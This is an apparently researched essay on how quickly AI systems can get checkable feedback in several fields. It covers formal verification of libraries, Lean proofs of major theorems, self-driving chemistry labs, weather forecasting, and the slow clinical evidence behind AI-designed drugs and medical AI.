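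The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Anthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации* (2026). A typical proof has 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. That is too much for people to review, but they don't have to, because Rocq checked it. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, patched them, and formally verified the patched versions. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, one bug in an image decoder needed about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory to appear. Random testing would be very unlikely to trigger it.

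The ratio of 20 years to a few weeks doesn't measure the speed-up, because the two projects proved different things. The seL4 team proved that their code does everything its specification requires, while most of the new theorems only rule out crashes. An image decoder that turned every photograph into a black square could satisfy one. The new theorems cover the parts of a library that its test program reaches, compiled for RISC-V processors, with a single thread and a simplified model of Linux. Most computers and phones use other processors, so the proofs don't directly cover the versions that run there. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs that it couldn't prove, so the 239 are the successes from a longer list.

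In the same project, Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for the format. This is closer to the seL4 proof, but still much simpler than verifying an operating system. Writing proofs clearly takes far less effort than it used to, but the 123 libraries were easy to specify because people had spent years writing fuzz tests for them.

### When the specification is wrong or incomplete

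Most programs have no ready-made specification. Anthropic tested how much this matters with 21 old bugs in which a program broke one of its own rules, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes. Claude Mythos 5 examined the code before the fix and tried to find an input that would trigger the bug:

| Method | Claude has to infer the rule | Researchers supply the rule |
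|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal proofs of correctness | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

The model could nearly always find the bug once it knew what the program was supposed to do. Newer models are better at working out what a program is supposed to do. In code review without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement comes from memory, since Claude Opus 5 and later models could recall most of the bugs disclosed by 2024. On the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none and Mythos 5.2 found five.

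Models can also write specifications, but checking them is harder than checking proofs. In a test that ScienceToStartup summarises, Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8 per cent of problems, and an automatic comparison also accepted 81.3 per cent. The specifications are only "arguably" valid because no checker can settle whether a specification captures what somebody wanted.

On larger projects, people have kept this part of the work. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,595 agent sessions spent on one part of a compression library. The agents wrote the proofs, but people decided on every specification. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Succinct reports that verifying the mathematics of one of its own papers took one to two times as long as writing the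 paper. A mistake in the definitions behind the proof had weakened one theorem, and the team found most such problems only after building a tool that made the statements easier for people to read.

A specification can sometimes be tested like a program. In the Anthropic project, Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matched a formal specification of the language. That specification might have been wrong, so the developers compared the new interpreter with the standard one on more than 1.7 million random programs. The two agreed on 99.95 per cent of them, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

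Bugs can also lie just outside the proof. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), the blogger kirancodes had a Claude agent attack lean-zip for a weekend, with over 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find that a 156-byte file could crash the part that opens archives, which nobody had verified. It found a more serious flaw in Lean's own runtime, the code that every Lean program needs in order to run. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserved $n+24$, and for the largest possible $n$ this sum overflows:

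$$(2^{64}-1)+24 \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

The runtime set aside 23 bytes and then tried to read far more data into them. The proofs about lean-zip had assumed that the runtime worked. Security researchers have also found flaws in commercially developed verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) follows up on five vulnerabilities in Cryspen's cryptographic libraries.

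Proofs need maintenance too. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a seven-year-old proof that a newer version of the prover could no longer complete, although the code was still correct. Repairing it would have taken several days, so Ochem, who works for a company that sells verification tools, gave the job to an agent. Every time a self-improving program changes, its successor needs a new or repaired proof.

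### Which software tasks have cheap checks

Loops can run fastest on tasks where something already defines the right answer. When an agent makes a program faster, the old version supplies the correct outputs. When an agent translates a program into another language, the old code can serve as the specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* generates that specification automatically, so one tool can check translations of many programs. A faithful translation also preserves any mistakes in the original, so this method works only for code people are already happy with.

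Developers can't judge a new calendar layout by checking whether it matches an old version. They can show it to some users and see whether those users miss fewer appointments, but that takes weeks, and a layout that helps in the first week may annoy people by the tenth.

Security flaws can take much longer to find. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that in a 2026 scan of 25 open-source projects, Claude found a conflict between two settings that had gone unnoticed for 21 years. One setting made users prove their identity with a certificate, and the other was meant to delay that check but switched it off. Tests that cover each setting alone would miss a fault like this. The 25 projects had more than 17,000 settings, or about 680 each, which makes some 231,000 possible pairs per project. AI is now finding such faults much sooner, but years without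 a known break-in are weak evidence that code is secure.

Maintainability takes the longest to measure, because badly organised code makes extra work for whoever has to change it later. Developers can ask reviewers or models to predict how much, but they can't check those predictions until the code is changed. If the bug-fixing agent completes one round of self-improvement a day, it will have gone through about a thousand rounds by the time its developers have three years of experience with the first generation's patches.

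## Mathematics and the natural sciences: proofs, measurements and experiments

A program can check whether a mathematical proof follows from its assumptions without new facts about the world, so mathematicians don't have to wait years to learn whether a theorem is true. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) note in *Public Data for Health* that AI has recently begun to add knowledge in fields like mathematics, where people can verify a breakthrough without new data. They expect many of the remaining advances against disease to need more observations as well as better models.

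### What Lean checks

In Lean, every expression has a type, which is a label for the kind of thing it is. The number 3 has the type "natural number". A mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of it is anything that has that type. To check a proof, a small program called the kernel works out the proof's type and compares it with the statement. Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even:

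1. By definition, $a$ is even if there is a whole number $k$ with $a = 2k$.
2. The proof is a function. Its inputs are two even numbers, $2k$ and $2m$, and its output is the number $k+m$ with a derivation of $2k+2m = 2(k+m)$.
3. The kernel checks that every step of the derivation correctly applies a rule or an earlier theorem.

The Lean kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, whether it has three lines or three million. But Lean lets an author mark a missing step with the word "sorry" or add new axioms, so someone has to confirm that the finished proof contains neither.

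As with software specifications, the kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches what the author meant. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. The school arithmetic rule $a-b+b=a$ is therefore false for these numbers, and a translator who forgets this may state the wrong theorem. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything follows from them and Lean will accept the proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a May 2026 paper from Meta that claimed to formalise 26 mathematics textbooks was full of errors.

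Even when the formal statement is right, the proof that people read can be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrated this with a simple theorem:

$$x^3-x^2-x+1 \ge 0 \quad\text{for all } x\ge -1$$

They gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that factorises the left side as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. At $x=0$ this product is −1, but the left side is 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the result. The Lean proof is correct, but the proof they started with is still wrong.

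They found similar mismatches in a much more important proof. In September 2026, an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning that the predicted speed becomes infinite at some point. One estimate in the written paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and is therefore weaker. For another estimate, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

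None of this casts doubt on the theorem. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But the written paper still needs human readers. Bastounis and colleagues also show that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. That is a worst-case result, so models could still translate most papers well.

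### Proved one day and checked the next

The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, is about how sharply waves can focus. Ripples that converge on a point can briefly form a very high peak. Roughly, the conjecture is that such extreme focusing never lasts, so the wave is much less concentrated at a typical moment.

It implies another famous conjecture, about turning a needle. In 1917 Sōichi Kakeya asked how small an area a needle could sweep while turning to point in every direction. For an infinitely thin needle, the area can be as small as anyone likes, but not zero. A needle with some thickness needs a minimum amount of space, and the Kakeya conjecture limits how quickly that minimum can shrink as the needle gets thinner. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. In Quanta Magazine's *'Once in a Century' Proof Settles Math's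 Kakeya Conjecture* (2025), one mathematician called their proof "a once-in-a-century kind of result".

IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (2026), a Chinese summary of OpenAI's announcement, reports that OpenAI obtained a model's proof of the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension on 18 October 2026 and had a Lean version the next day. The proof, which according to the summary depends on a newly constructed auxiliary equation, also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The same model family's disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers, was also formalized in Lean within a day.

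OpenAI released both versions of the smoothing proof on 26 October, after asking outside experts how to release them. Formal checking had taken a day, and the consultation took most of the following week. Anyone who trusted the formal statement could already rely on the theorem, but other mathematicians most want to understand the new equation and use it elsewhere. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "raw research data", and the company recruited experts to organise groups to study the results.

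When OpenAI tried ten research-level problems in February, it noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By early September, a group of Anthropic's agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of code. Two months later the same job took 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math then formalised the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which fills tens of thousands of pages and which no one person had fully understood. Quanta Magazine reports that Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers in the process, all minor and correctable.

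### A shortage of readers

Henry Yuen proved part of a theorem in quantum computing in 2016 and meant to return to the rest, but an OpenAI model proved it first. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the proof is correct because there is a Lean version, but expects to need time to digest it. He found the accompanying record of the model's reasoning interesting but opaque.

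Few people can read a proof like that, and each has limited time. A result without a formal proof depends entirely on them. OpenAI is keeping a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, with a committee of five physicists. They want to be convinced it is correct before they release it.

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. A week later, more than 7,000 people had signed it, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). The medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they object to companies using those problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding. It used to be a good proxy because people rarely solved a famous problem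 without finding a new idea and explaining it to others. 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese report on the statement, also lists complaints that companies announce results before anyone has written them up properly or credited earlier work, and that students lose the problems on which they learn to do research.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that these objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians already accepted arguments too long for any one person to absorb. He adds that it may take many mathematicians to interpret an AI's proof, as it sometimes does with a human one. This has worked at least once. After an OpenAI model solved a problem in May about distances between points, nine outside mathematicians verified, shortened and explained the proof, according to The Decoder's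 *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. But nine experts is a lot for one result, and OpenAI released hundreds on a single day in October.

Submissions to arXiv have also grown, doubling in less than a year in some areas of mathematics, according to METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program* reports that arXiv has announced one-year bans for submissions with clear signs of unchecked model output or invented references. The bans deter careless papers but don't help with correct papers that nobody has time to read.

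Conferences could go further by limiting how many papers each author may submit, or by asking for a video in which an author explains the work. A video would test whether the author understands the work, which matters more once authors can submit correct proofs they couldn't have written.

Good problems may run short too. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the Fields medallist Terence Tao compares fruitful open problems to a resource that people are mining without renewing. A rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it, which gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves. For a self-improvement loop, this shortage is harder to fix than a shortage of proofs, because Lean checks only whether a proof is correct and can't help a model decide which theorems are worth proving.

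### Forecasts that the weather scores

Weather forecasters have no proof checker, but they can soon compare their forecasts with what happened. Five days after forecasting a hurricane's position, they can measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions. This score is also unusually hard to game, because forecasters can't influence the storm's path.

Developers can also test a new model on old weather. Forty years of daily records provide about 14,600 start dates for forecasts, and a computer can run and score those forecasts long before the next season. Hurricanes are much rarer, so evidence about how well a model forecasts them builds up more slowly.

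AI has improved these forecasts a lot. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the GraphCast model on weather from 2018, after training it only on earlier years. It beat the leading conventional model, which calculates the physics of the atmosphere, in 90 per cent of 1,380 comparisons. It also predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones, including hurricanes, more accurately. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025.

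### How a self-driving laboratory works

A chemist can't look up the result of an experiment that nobody has done. A self-driving laboratory uses robots to run the experiment and software to choose the next one. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders this way:

1. Researchers give it a target, a compound that calculations predict to be stable.
2. A model trained on published papers suggests starting powders and a furnace temperature.
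3. Robots weigh and mix the powders and heat them for hours.
4. A robot grinds the product and puts it in an instrument that records how it scatters X-rays.
5. Software compares the X-ray pattern with the expected one and estimates how much of the product is the target.
6. If the target makes up less than half, the software uses the results so far to choose another recipe, and the robots go back to step 3.

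Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that in 17 days A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds, which they described as novel. The lab tried 355 recipes, about 21 a day, and 37 per cent of them produced their target.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined A-Lab's products and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. The robots had mixed and heated powders around the clock, but Leeman's team found that the software's reading of X-ray patterns in step 5 was unreliable, so it had misjudged the products. They also judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials.

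In *A mobile robotic chemist* (2020), Benjamin Burger and colleagues described a more convincing result from a robot at the University of Liverpool. The robot searched for a mixture that uses light to release hydrogen from water, and could vary ten ingredients and conditions. In eight days it ran 688 experiments and found a mixture six times as active as the one it started with. An instrument measured the hydrogen directly, so a higher score meant more hydrogen, whatever the mixture contained. However, the baseline was the team's own, and the set-up took about two years to build.

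Both laboratories work quickly for chemistry but slowly compared with software. A laboratory can find better recipes much faster than it can measure whether its method of finding them has improved. Suppose A-Lab's designers wanted to know whether a new recipe model succeeds 42 per cent of the time instead of 37. To detect that difference reliably, they would have to test about 1,500 recipes from each version, or 3,000 in total. At 21 recipes a day, the comparison would take almost five months.

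### What a simulator gets wrong

A-Lab's targets came from simulations, which can screen huge numbers of compounds without anyone having to make them. The simulations assigned each element fixed positions of its own in the crystal. In real materials, different elements often share positions at random, and the result is frequently a material that chemists already know. Leeman and colleagues trace many of the false discoveries to this simplification, which entered the project at step 1, before the robots did any work. Researchers simplify in this way because disorder takes a lot of computation to model.

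A long search makes such errors worse, because it favours candidates that the simulator overrates. If true quality $q$ and the simulator's error both follow bell curves around zero, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the expected quality of a candidate with simulated score $s$ is:

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\; s$$

If the simulator's error and the candidates' true quality have equal variances, a candidate is on average only half as good as its score. If both variances are 1, the best of 10,000 candidates will score about 5.4 and have a true quality of about 2.7. Picking that candidate is still far better than picking one at random, so the simulator is useful for choosing what to test in the laboratory, though it can't replace the test.

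Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) point out in *Discovery Foundation Models* that a surprising experimental result may mean the theory is wrong, but it may also come from an error in the simulator, the measurement or the way someone followed the protocol. A system that always rejects the theory after such a result will discard good ideas.

### AI's ideas in the laboratory

AI can also propose hypotheses for laboratories to test. Robin, an agent system built by the non-profit FutureHouse, suggested that the glaucoma drug ripasudil might treat dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. People ran the laboratory experiments, according to R&D World. Only clinical testing can show whether ripasudil helps patients with the disease.

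The same article reports that Google's Co-Scientist took two days to produce a hypothesis that a team at Imperial College London had spent years establishing. The comparison favours the AI, because much of the team's time went into showing that the hypothesis was right, while Co-Scientist only had to rank it first in a list.

Yang and colleagues describe GALILEO, a system that covers more of the research cycle. It uses biological data to pick a target in the body, designs peptides (short chains of amino acids) to act on it, and has robots make and test them. People repeat important tests by hand with different methods. Over five rounds, the measurements changed how the system rated possible targets, which tests it chose and how it designed the next molecules. These results come from GALILEO's own developers, who present them as a case study, so they don't show how much better GALILEO is than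 a good team without it.

Analysis is speeding up much more than experiments. *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes how thousands of agents went through existing data on millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. They identified possible biological mechanisms, which scientists now have to test. If the analysis used to take one month and the tests take six, cutting the analysis to half an hour shortens the project from seven months to about six.

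Agents can also struggle when they run a whole project alone. In July 2026, researchers gave agents six days, thousands of dollars and the questions behind two unpublished papers on machine learning. The original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Two papers are a small sample, and the judges knew how they had answered the questions themselves. But one failure they listed was that the agents did not back out of dead ends properly. That would be especially wasteful in a laboratory, where every further step uses up materials and weeks.

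### Have discoveries become more frequent?

The rate of discovery might not have changed, even with a few striking results. For its August 2026 study, METR had AI agents collect public records of discoveries in three areas, then checked whether the pace changed around January.

| Area | Examples | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Software security | cURL flaws: 9 in 2025, 36 by late June 2026. OpenSSL flaws: 6 in 2025, 39 by early August | Sharp acceleration |
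| Mathematics | Combinatorics papers on arXiv: 377 in January, 743 in July. AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists | Some acceleration, hard to measure |
| Optimisation | Seven records, including chess programs, data compression and the speed of training a small language model | No clear acceleration |

The mathematics row is already out of date, because it stops before the Navier–Stokes proof and the results of October. Counts of papers are weak evidence by themselves. In June, Brand (2026) analysed arXiv papers in *Where is the acceleration of science?* and found that they contained no more theorems, figures or tables each than before, and that errors in theorems had not become rarer since 2022. The security figures also need careful interpretation. VulnCheck found that the number of known flaws grew by 45 per cent in the first half of 2026, compared with the previous six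 months, while the number that attackers were known to exploit grew by 10 per cent. Many of the new flaws may never have been exploited anyway, though exploitation can also lag discovery by months or years.

The optimisation row is the most surprising, because improvements there are easy to check. Anyone can time a training run, and volunteers test each version of the chess program Stockfish over 20,000 games on fixed hardware. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of speeding up. If easy checking were enough for rapid progress, progress on these records should have been among the first to speed up.

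METR suggests several explanations, including that people have spent far more on AI searches for security flaws, that some problems suit language models better, and that AI companies keep their own efficiency gains secret. Specialists may also have tuned these programs for so long that few easy improvements are left. Public evidence isn't enough to tell which of these explanations are right, and secrecy matters most for optimisation that speeds up AI itself.

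### Discoveries that improve the AI

Most of these discoveries leave the AI that made them unchanged. A better hurricane forecast doesn't make the next forecasting model easier to build, and the proof of local smoothing doesn't speed up the training of a language model. Science becomes part of recursive self-improvement only if something from the research reaches the successor.

Some discoveries are about computing, so companies can use them directly, as Google did when AlphaEvolve sped up the training of Gemini. In METR's data, the closest public equivalent is a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. AI had been credited with five contributions, which account for a fairly small share of the progress. The disproof of the exponential time hypothesis might eventually lead to faster algorithms too, but someone still has to find them.

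A discovery in any field can also become training material. Mathematics is well suited to this because Lean checks proofs automatically, so a company can train a model on millions of them without paying anyone to review them. Laboratory results arrive far more slowly, and a misread X-ray pattern would enter the training data as a success.

Finally, a system can keep what it learned about doing research. After its five rounds, GALILEO condensed its results into a rule for designing peptides that later projects can start from. Adding this rule is a change to the harness, like the bug-fixing agent's line about running tests. Yang and colleagues would count such a lesson as a transferable skill only once it has worked outside the project that produced it. For a rule about peptides, that means making and testing more peptides.

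## Medicine: years between a change and its result

A peptide that works in a laboratory can still fail in patients, and finding out usually takes years of trials. This delay affects both AI that helps find new drugs and AI that hospitals use directly, for example to read scans. Developers can update the hospital systems with data from later patients. A drug trial improves AI only if developers use the result to train or correct the system that proposed the drug.

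### From a target to an approved drug

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine (2026), the company developing it, used AI to choose both the target and the molecule. It has gone through most of the steps that a new drug needs:

1. Choose a target, usually a protein that plays a part in the disease. Insilico's software combined data from scarred tissue with papers and patents, and ranked a protein called TNIK first among the candidates of its type.
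2. Design a molecule that acts on the target. A generative model proposes structures, and chemists make and test the best ones, typically 60 to 200 per project at Insilico.
3. Test the molecule in cells and animals.
4. Run a phase 1 trial, mainly to check safety and find a dose. Rentosertib's had 78 healthy volunteers.
5. Run a phase 2 trial, which looks for signs that the drug works in patients.
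6. Run phase 3 trials, which are larger and test whether it works well enough to justify its risks.
7. Apply for approval.

The first two steps took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the paper on rentosertib's discovery. Insilico puts the usual time at two and a half to four years. The later steps take much longer. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated these averages from data for 2000 to 2018:

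| Stage | Months until the next stage | Cost, $ million | Candidates that go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31.2 | 11.8 | 68.0% |
| Phase 1 | 16.6 | 7.1 | 60.2% |
| Phase 2 | 27.2 | 21.0 | 35.9% |
| Phase 3 | 25.9 | 89.3 | 65.5% |
| Review by the US regulator, the FDA | 16.2 | 2.6 | 88.3% |

The months add up to 9.8 years, and the percentages multiply to 8.5 per cent. A candidate that reaches phase 1 has a one in eight chance of approval. Sertkaya and colleagues put the average cost of a successful drug at $173 million, including studies after approval. Including the cost of failed drugs raises the average to $516 million, and adding the return that investors could have earned elsewhere raises it to $879 million.

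### Faster discovery or fewer failures

Suppose a drug takes 12 years, four of them for discovery, and AI makes discovery instant. The other eight years remain, so the whole process is only 12/8 = 1.5 times as fast. Slow checking limits any improvement cycle in the same way. Rentosertib's discovery took 18 months, at most two and a half years less than Insilico's figure for traditional discovery. Saving two and a half years would make a 12-year process about 1.26 times as fast.

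The clinical stages have not been getting shorter. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that clinical development, measured more broadly than in the table, took an average of 9.7 years for 2023, 8.9 for 2024 and 10 for 2025. One cause was the wait between trials, which IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found had grown by three months.

A higher success rate would not bring any particular drug to patients sooner, but it would produce more drugs from the same number of trials. The spending needed for one approval, failures included, is

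$$\text{cost per approval} = \sum_j \frac{c_j}{P_j}$$

where $c_j$ is the cost of stage $j$ and $P_j$ is the chance that a candidate entering that stage reaches approval. With the averages in the table, the sum is $454 million. The other two rows below each raise one success rate by 45 per cent:

| Success rates | Approved, of those entering phase 1 | Cost per approval |
|---|---|---|
| Averages from the table | 12.5% | $454 million |
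| Phase 1 rises from 60 to 87.5% | 18.2% | $393 million |
| Phase 2 rises from 36 to 52% | 18.2% | $362 million |

Both improvements produce the same number of extra drugs, but the phase 2 improvement saves 50% more. Better phase 1 results don't reduce the number of phase 2 trials a company pays for per approval. So far, AI's apparent advantage is in phase 1.

### What rentosertib's trial found

Rentosertib's phase 2a trial, a small, early form of phase 2, randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 sites in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors knew who received what. The trial mainly tested safety, and rates of adverse events were similar in all four groups. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* mentions rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium, and says patients could stay on their existing medicines.

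The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group taking 60 mg once a day, the highest single dose, and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group. The rise is encouraging because lung capacity normally declines in this disease.

But each group had only about 18 patients. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives confidence intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the 60 mg group and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for placebo. A rough calculation from these gives a range of −11 to +248 ml for the drug's advantage over placebo, so chance could still explain the difference. The quality-of-life data were inconclusive, and twelve weeks is too short to show whether patients live longer.

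The phase 3 trial will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients for a year. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), the first patient received a dose in September 2026, and the trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. Those three years are twice as long as Insilico needed to find the target and the molecule. If the drug fails, the company will have one more piece of evidence about how well its software chooses targets.

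### How other AI-designed drugs have done

No drug that AI discovered had full FDA approval as of October 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda bought for $4 billion. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that in two phase 3 trials, 61 and 52 per cent of patients on the drug improved by at least 90 per cent after 16 weeks, compared with 5 and 4 per cent on placebo. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that over 35 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, more than 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu, an approved drug of the same type. Takeda expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027.

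These trials were large and their results clear, so zasocitinib very probably works. They are much weaker evidence about AI's contribution, because Nimbus, which discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a target that researchers already knew. Nimbus's head of research has said that "first AI-approved drug" isn't the term he would use.

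Other candidates have failed, including Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, which never got beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Judging AI-discovered drugs fairly requires looking at the whole group. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* cites a count by Jayatunga and colleagues in which 21 of 24 succeeded in phase 1 (87.5 per cent) and 4 of 10 in phase 2 (40 per cent). With only ten drugs in phase 2, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 17 to 69 per cent, so the result is compatible with a success rate anywhere from half the industry's average to nearly double it.

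A newer comparison had a similar result. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75 per cent of small companies' AI-enabled drugs succeeded in phase 1, well above the rate for similar companies' other drugs. In phase 2, the two groups had about the same success rate. The sample is again small, and the industry's overall success rate hasn't changed.

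*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, such as whether the body absorbs and tolerates it, and AI has become good at designing molecules. Phase 2 also tests whether acting on the drug's target helps patients, which depends on biology that nobody fully understands. Even the phase 1 advantage may not be due to AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports Bender and colleagues' objection that many AI drug projects use familiar targets and chemistry, which are less likely to cause safety problems anyway. *AI in Drug Discovery* (Khairil, Koay and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI speeds up early discovery but leaves the odds of approval at roughly the industry's 8 to 12 per cent.

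Choosing better targets is the obvious next step, but ten phase 2 results are too few to learn much from, so Stanford researchers turned to old trials of all kinds of drugs. Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?* describes how their agents catalogued about 50,000 trials in less than a week. Drugs were 48 per cent more likely to reach the market if their target was concentrated in particular types of cell and its gene behaved like an on-off switch. An increase of that size would be worth as much as either improvement in the table above. But this is a pattern in past data, and only new trials can show whether choosing targets this way reduces failures.

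### Surrogate outcomes

Trials can give earlier answers by measuring a surrogate outcome, which is something that changes sooner than the outcome patients care about. Blood pressure is a surrogate for strokes, and lung capacity in the rentosertib trial is a surrogate for survival. A surrogate is useful only if a treatment that improves it also improves the real outcome. It isn't enough that the two are correlated in untreated patients.

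The best-known failure involves irregular heartbeats. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing the extra heartbeats saved lives. It enrolled only people in whom the drugs had already done so, which meant that the treatment had worked for every participant by the surrogate measure. Debra Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that after ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate, from 3.5 to 8.3 per cent.

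A search that scored drugs by how well they suppressed extra heartbeats would have ranked these drugs near the top, no matter how many patients it tested. A drug can still improve a measurement like this without helping patients. In September 2026, Novartis announced that pelacarsen, which lowers blood levels of a cholesterol-carrying particle, had not reduced heart attacks or strokes in a late-stage trial.

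### Cheaper feedback from records, shared trials and simulations

In trial emulation, researchers imitate a trial using the records of patients who have already been treated. They pick people who would have qualified for the trial, compare those who took one drug with those who took another, and adjust for differences between the groups. Shirley Wang and colleagues tested this in 2023 by emulating 32 real trials with insurance records. The estimated effects correlated with the trials' results at 0.82. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design the records could match closely and 0.53 for the other 16.

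This is good enough to suggest new uses for existing drugs, and it takes months instead of years. It can't replace a trial of a new molecule such as rentosertib, which has no past patients. The adjustment can also miss the reason a doctor chose one drug over another, such as how frail a patient looked.

Adaptive trials save time while keeping random assignment. Researchers can drop a failing drug or add a new one while the trial runs, following rules fixed in advance. In a platform trial such as HEALEY, for ALS, several drugs share one placebo group. Researchers assign about 160 participants to each drug's part of the trial, where about 120 take the drug and 40 take a placebo. With four drugs, they can compare the 120 people on each drug with all 160 on placebo, using 640 participants in total. Four separate trials with groups of those sizes would need 1,120.

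*Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* assumes that a combined phase 2 and 3 trial of this kind takes 37 months, compared with 6.7 years for the two phases in sequence. That would cut a 12-year process to about 8.4 years, a 1.43-fold speed-up, which is almost as much as making discovery instant would achieve. The saving comes mainly from combining the phases, so ordinary trials could also achieve some of it by combining them. ALS also suits these trials unusually well because it progresses fast enough for six months of follow-up to be informative.

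The largest potential saving comes from simulated patients. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters report from October 2026, describes how the company BioinvestGPT predicted the results of six major trials in advance and got five right. Coin tosses would get at least five right 11 per cent of the time, so the record is promising but short. The one mistake was predicting success for pelacarsen. Simulators are trained on existing knowledge of biology, so they are likely to reproduce the mistaken assumptions behind a drug like that. Companies can still use them to decide which trials to run first, much as chemists use simulations to choose compounds for the laboratory.

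### When the medical AI itself changes

An AI that reads scans can be updated in days, but evidence about its mistakes takes much longer to collect. Kristina Lång and colleagues in Sweden ran one of the largest randomised trials of medical AI, with about 106,000 women who came for breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as is usual. In the other, AI scored the scans for risk, and a second radiologist read only the highest-scoring ones.

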